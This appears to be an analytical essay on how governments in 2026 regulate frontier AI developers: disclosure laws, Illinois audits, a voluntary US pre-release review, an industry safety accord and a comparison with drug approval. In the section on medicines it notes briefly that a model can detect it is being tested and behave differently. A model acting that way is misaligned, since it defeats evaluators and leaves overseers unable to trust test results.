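A law can require a developer to publish information, test its models, accept an outside check or wait before releasing them. A duty to do one of these doesn't imply the others. A developer can publish an honest report on weak tests, or run good tests and release the model before anyone has studied the results.

| Rule | Publish or report | Test | Outside check | Wait |
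|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for the most capable models | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | As the developer's framework provides | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | None | No |
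| Illinois' SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yearly audit | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Government testing, if the developer agrees | None | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying, adds a requirement, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Even so, a shortage of evaluators both limits testing and weakens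 the legal duty to arrange it.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

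The three state laws are very similar apart from the audit requirement in Illinois, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. They must also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

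These laws make some voluntary promises enforceable, but developers still decide what to promise. A developer whose framework calls for outside testing "when available and feasible", as OpenAI's does, can probably comply without any outside testing.

The laws also apply only to certain models. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. A model that reached the same abilities with less computing would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

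### The audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies have so far reported about themselves.

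The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer can insist that auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies.

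These are better terms than most outside evaluators get now, but the auditor examines the company's compliance and doesn't have to test its models. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audit is also annual, so the auditor might not discover that a developer had skipped a promised test until several newer models had come out. The main benefit is probably deterrence, since a company that expects someone to read its records has more reason to run the tests it describes.

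Developers must publish the report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could lawfully say that none were. A developer can also publish the report on release day, too late for outsiders to use it to find faults before customers do.

The same text includes a requirement somewhat like a licence. From January 2027, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement mostly identifies the company and its contacts, and the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

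Illinois's penalties are small for large AI developers. Levi and colleagues report a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In early 2025, OpenAI was spending about $3 million on research and development every two hours. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

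Illinois legislators moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, they also amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and company secrets. Didech, who supports the bill, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the audits. This is plausible because checking a handful of companies once a year takes far fewer specialists than testing every release.

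### Federal review in 2026

In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed its testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI could now test the models of five large developers, but only because they had agreed to it.

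President Trump rejected a draft executive order on government review of AI models on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, attributes this to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government's window for reviewing a model had been cut from 90 days to 30.

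Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, developers may give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when those partners get the model. If the public gets it later, officials may have longer, but the order doesn't guarantee this.

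The review covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly in biology could fall outside it. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on developers for money. A second opinion from people with clearance seems worth a few days of a short review period, because classified tests are hard for anyone else to check.

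In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed three ways the voluntary review could miss dangers. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The order also provided no new money.

The law firm Ropes & Gray takes the order more seriously, arguing in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the formally voluntary scheme builds significant institutions, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period. A later government could make the review compulsory more quickly if the staff and tests already existed, though it would need a new legal basis.

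### Orders and requests

The government soon showed that it could cut off access to a model without a law on testing. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department directive under export-control rules ended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

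Such a power is useful in an emergency but a poor substitute for a review. Officials used it after customers already had the model. Such a directive also doesn't specify which tests other developers should run or what results would be acceptable, so they can't prepare for it.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but OpenAI complied, and it made GPT-5.6 generally available 13 days after the preview.

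OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had just seen the government use a stronger power to shut off a competitor's best models, so the review may be less voluntary in practice than it is in law. Developers still don't know what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days produced any useful testing.

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for voluntary review, and that date passed without a public announcement. On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process applies only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control, and that it was unclear whether the government would ever publish the details. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind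 closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many of the details were still confidential a few days later.

Open models are exempt, even though testing before release matters most for a model that its developer can't withdraw. The likely reason is competition with Chinese companies, which publish capable open models. American officials have little power over a model that DeepSeek publishes in China, so a review that covered open models would mostly have slowed companies such as Meta and Nvidia. That is a real disadvantage, but avoiding it doesn't make an untested American open model any safer.

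Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, called the lack of a predictable process set out in law a "deeper problem". In his view, a voluntary scheme that covers only closed models puts most of the uncertainty on a few companies. Developers and their critics might both prefer published rules, but they would probably want different ones.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

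- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is more ambitious than the Illinois law in one respect. The outside auditor is supposed to check whether the controls work, and the controls cover training as well as release. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

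The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

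The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for those auditors to check. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped write. The accord also sets no deadline for telling the public the result.

### Government testers under pressure

The federal government was adding reviews while also restricting what its own testers could publish. In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its evaluations while agencies put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

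Congress began to ask in August why the centre was not publishing its findings, and in November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing them. A short pause to sort out which findings were secret would have been understandable, but this one had lasted months. ABC News contrasts this with car crash tests, whose results the US government publishes.

ABC News also reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Outsiders could compare the centre's findings with what the government did only if the centre published them.

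Britain's institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

An interruption of that length could use up all the time the institute would have had with a model, since developers report testing windows of two to three weeks at most. It also adds an official cause of delay to the commercial ones. If each government wants to see a model first, their reviews happen one after another, which either delays the release or leaves the last tester less time. Governments could test at the same time if they trusted each other with the results.

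A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would protect the institute if a developer lost interest in cooperating. It might work less well against American pressure. A company facing conflicting demands could delay its British launch, and British customers would then blame their own government.

### Why officials hold back

The most common argument against stricter rules is that they would help China. In the summer, Trump said he didn't want restrictions to mean that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". The White House had postponed the June order over fears for American competitiveness, according to Taft.

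This argument is strongest against rules that slow research. A month's wait before public release costs the developer revenue and delays benefits to customers, but the developer's staff can use the model in the meantime, and so can the government if it has access. China itself has required companies since 2023 to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of public chatbot, though the assessment is largely about political content. A short American review would probably have little effect on the technological race. A 90-day review of every update could have a larger effect, since it would also delay the income that pays for computing power.

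Governments also depend on the companies they oversee. Developers know the most about their models, own the computers that run them and employ many of the people who could design a good test. The December deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and the government's task force. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

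Some consultation is necessary, because a regulator that doesn't understand the models will write rules that are expensive or useless. But the companies' view of what is practical may then become the standard. Pritzker gave a harsher explanation when he signed the Illinois law, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He is a Democrat criticising a Republican president, and the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from that of a sincere belief that regulation does harm.

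Officials can expect blame whether they delay a model or approve it. If they delay it for a month, the developer and its customers know exactly what they have lost, but nobody finds out if the delay prevented an attack. If they approve a model that later helps an attacker, they share responsibility for the attack. A voluntary review with unpublished results avoids much of this blame, because the developer still decides whether to release the model and outsiders can't tell what officials knew. Officials seldom cite the risk of blame, but it would help explain why a government worried enough to review models has not taken formal responsibility for approving them.

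AI models also go out of date faster than governments can write rules for them. The first audits under the Illinois law come almost 18 months after its signing. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 22 models in that time. If the length of the tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 30-fold over the same period. Even the executive order's 60-day deadline came after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

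Legislators can keep new models from making a law obsolete by writing it in general terms. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and names no particular test. But AI auditing has few accepted standards yet, so auditors and developers will largely decide what the phrase means. It would be better for the law to cover what doesn't change quickly, such as access, time and the right to publish, and let a technical body update the tests.

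### A compulsory review period

Congress could make the voluntary review a legal requirement. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 draft that covers security testing of frontier models.

The best argument for a legal requirement is that it removes the penalty for waiting alone. In the earlier two-developer example, a law that applied to both would reduce the cost of waiting from $50 million to $5 million. Foreign companies would have to wait too if they wanted to sell in the country, though the law couldn't stop a developer abroad from publishing an open model.

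Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, which just meets the European guidance of 20 and is longer than the latest windows that OpenAI and Google have reported. A 90-day review would need many more testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together make about 20 main releases a year, so the average number under review at any time would be

20 × 30/365 ≈ 1.6

with a 30-day period, and 4.9 with a 90-day one. If each model occupied one full team throughout, the government would need at least two teams for the shorter period and five for the longer, before counting other developers or releases that come close together.

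Deciding which changes need a review is harder than choosing the number of days. Reviewing every update would make OpenAI wait a month to make ChatGPT sound more natural, but if only new models needed a review, a developer could avoid one by releasing a large improvement as a series of updates. Illinois leaves each developer to explain how it decides when a model has changed substantially. A regulator could instead require quick automated tests of every version, and a full review when the scores rose by more than a set amount. Developers would then have a reason to keep those scores down, so somebody else should run at least some of the tests.

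A law would also have to specify whether, when the review period ends, the developer needs approval to release the model or may release it unless officials object. If approval is required, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months. Under the second rule, the agency has to find evidence of danger within the period, and failing to find any is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The second rule seems more workable with today's tests, provided that officials can extend the review when they have a specific concern and must publish their reasons. It would guarantee evaluators time and access without implying that the government had certified the model as safe.

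Even a well-designed review before release would leave the risks of internal use to other measures, such as embedded assessments.

### The comparison with medicines

People who want AI systems to need approval before release often cite the rules for medicines. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and works, and it pays for the trials, which usually run in three phases with growing numbers of people. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for priority cases. Since 1992, applicants have paid fees that help fund the reviewers, in return for targets like these.

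Two features of this system would suit AI. The company has to produce the evidence, so regulators don't have to prove that a product is dangerous. The agency's income also grows with the number of applications, which would help with the problem of covering a rising number of models on a fixed budget.

The timing of drug review would not suit AI models. Ten months after submitting a model, Anthropic would have about 12 newer ones waiting if it kept up its 2026 pace. A drug company can bear the delay because a patent protects its product for years and the drug will still work in a decade, while an AI model may lose most of its commercial value within months.

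AI models also differ from drugs as products. An approved drug stays chemically the same, and it is tested for a particular illness in a particular group of patients. Developers keep changing a model, its tools and its instructions, and customers find uses that nobody tested. A model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't. Any harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, whereas a model can help one user harm many strangers.

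The most serious difference is in the evidence available. The FDA can demand proof because researchers know how to run a trial that provides it. Nobody can yet specify tests that would show a frontier model to be safe, so a regulator that insisted on such proof would have to either block every release or approve models on weak evidence.
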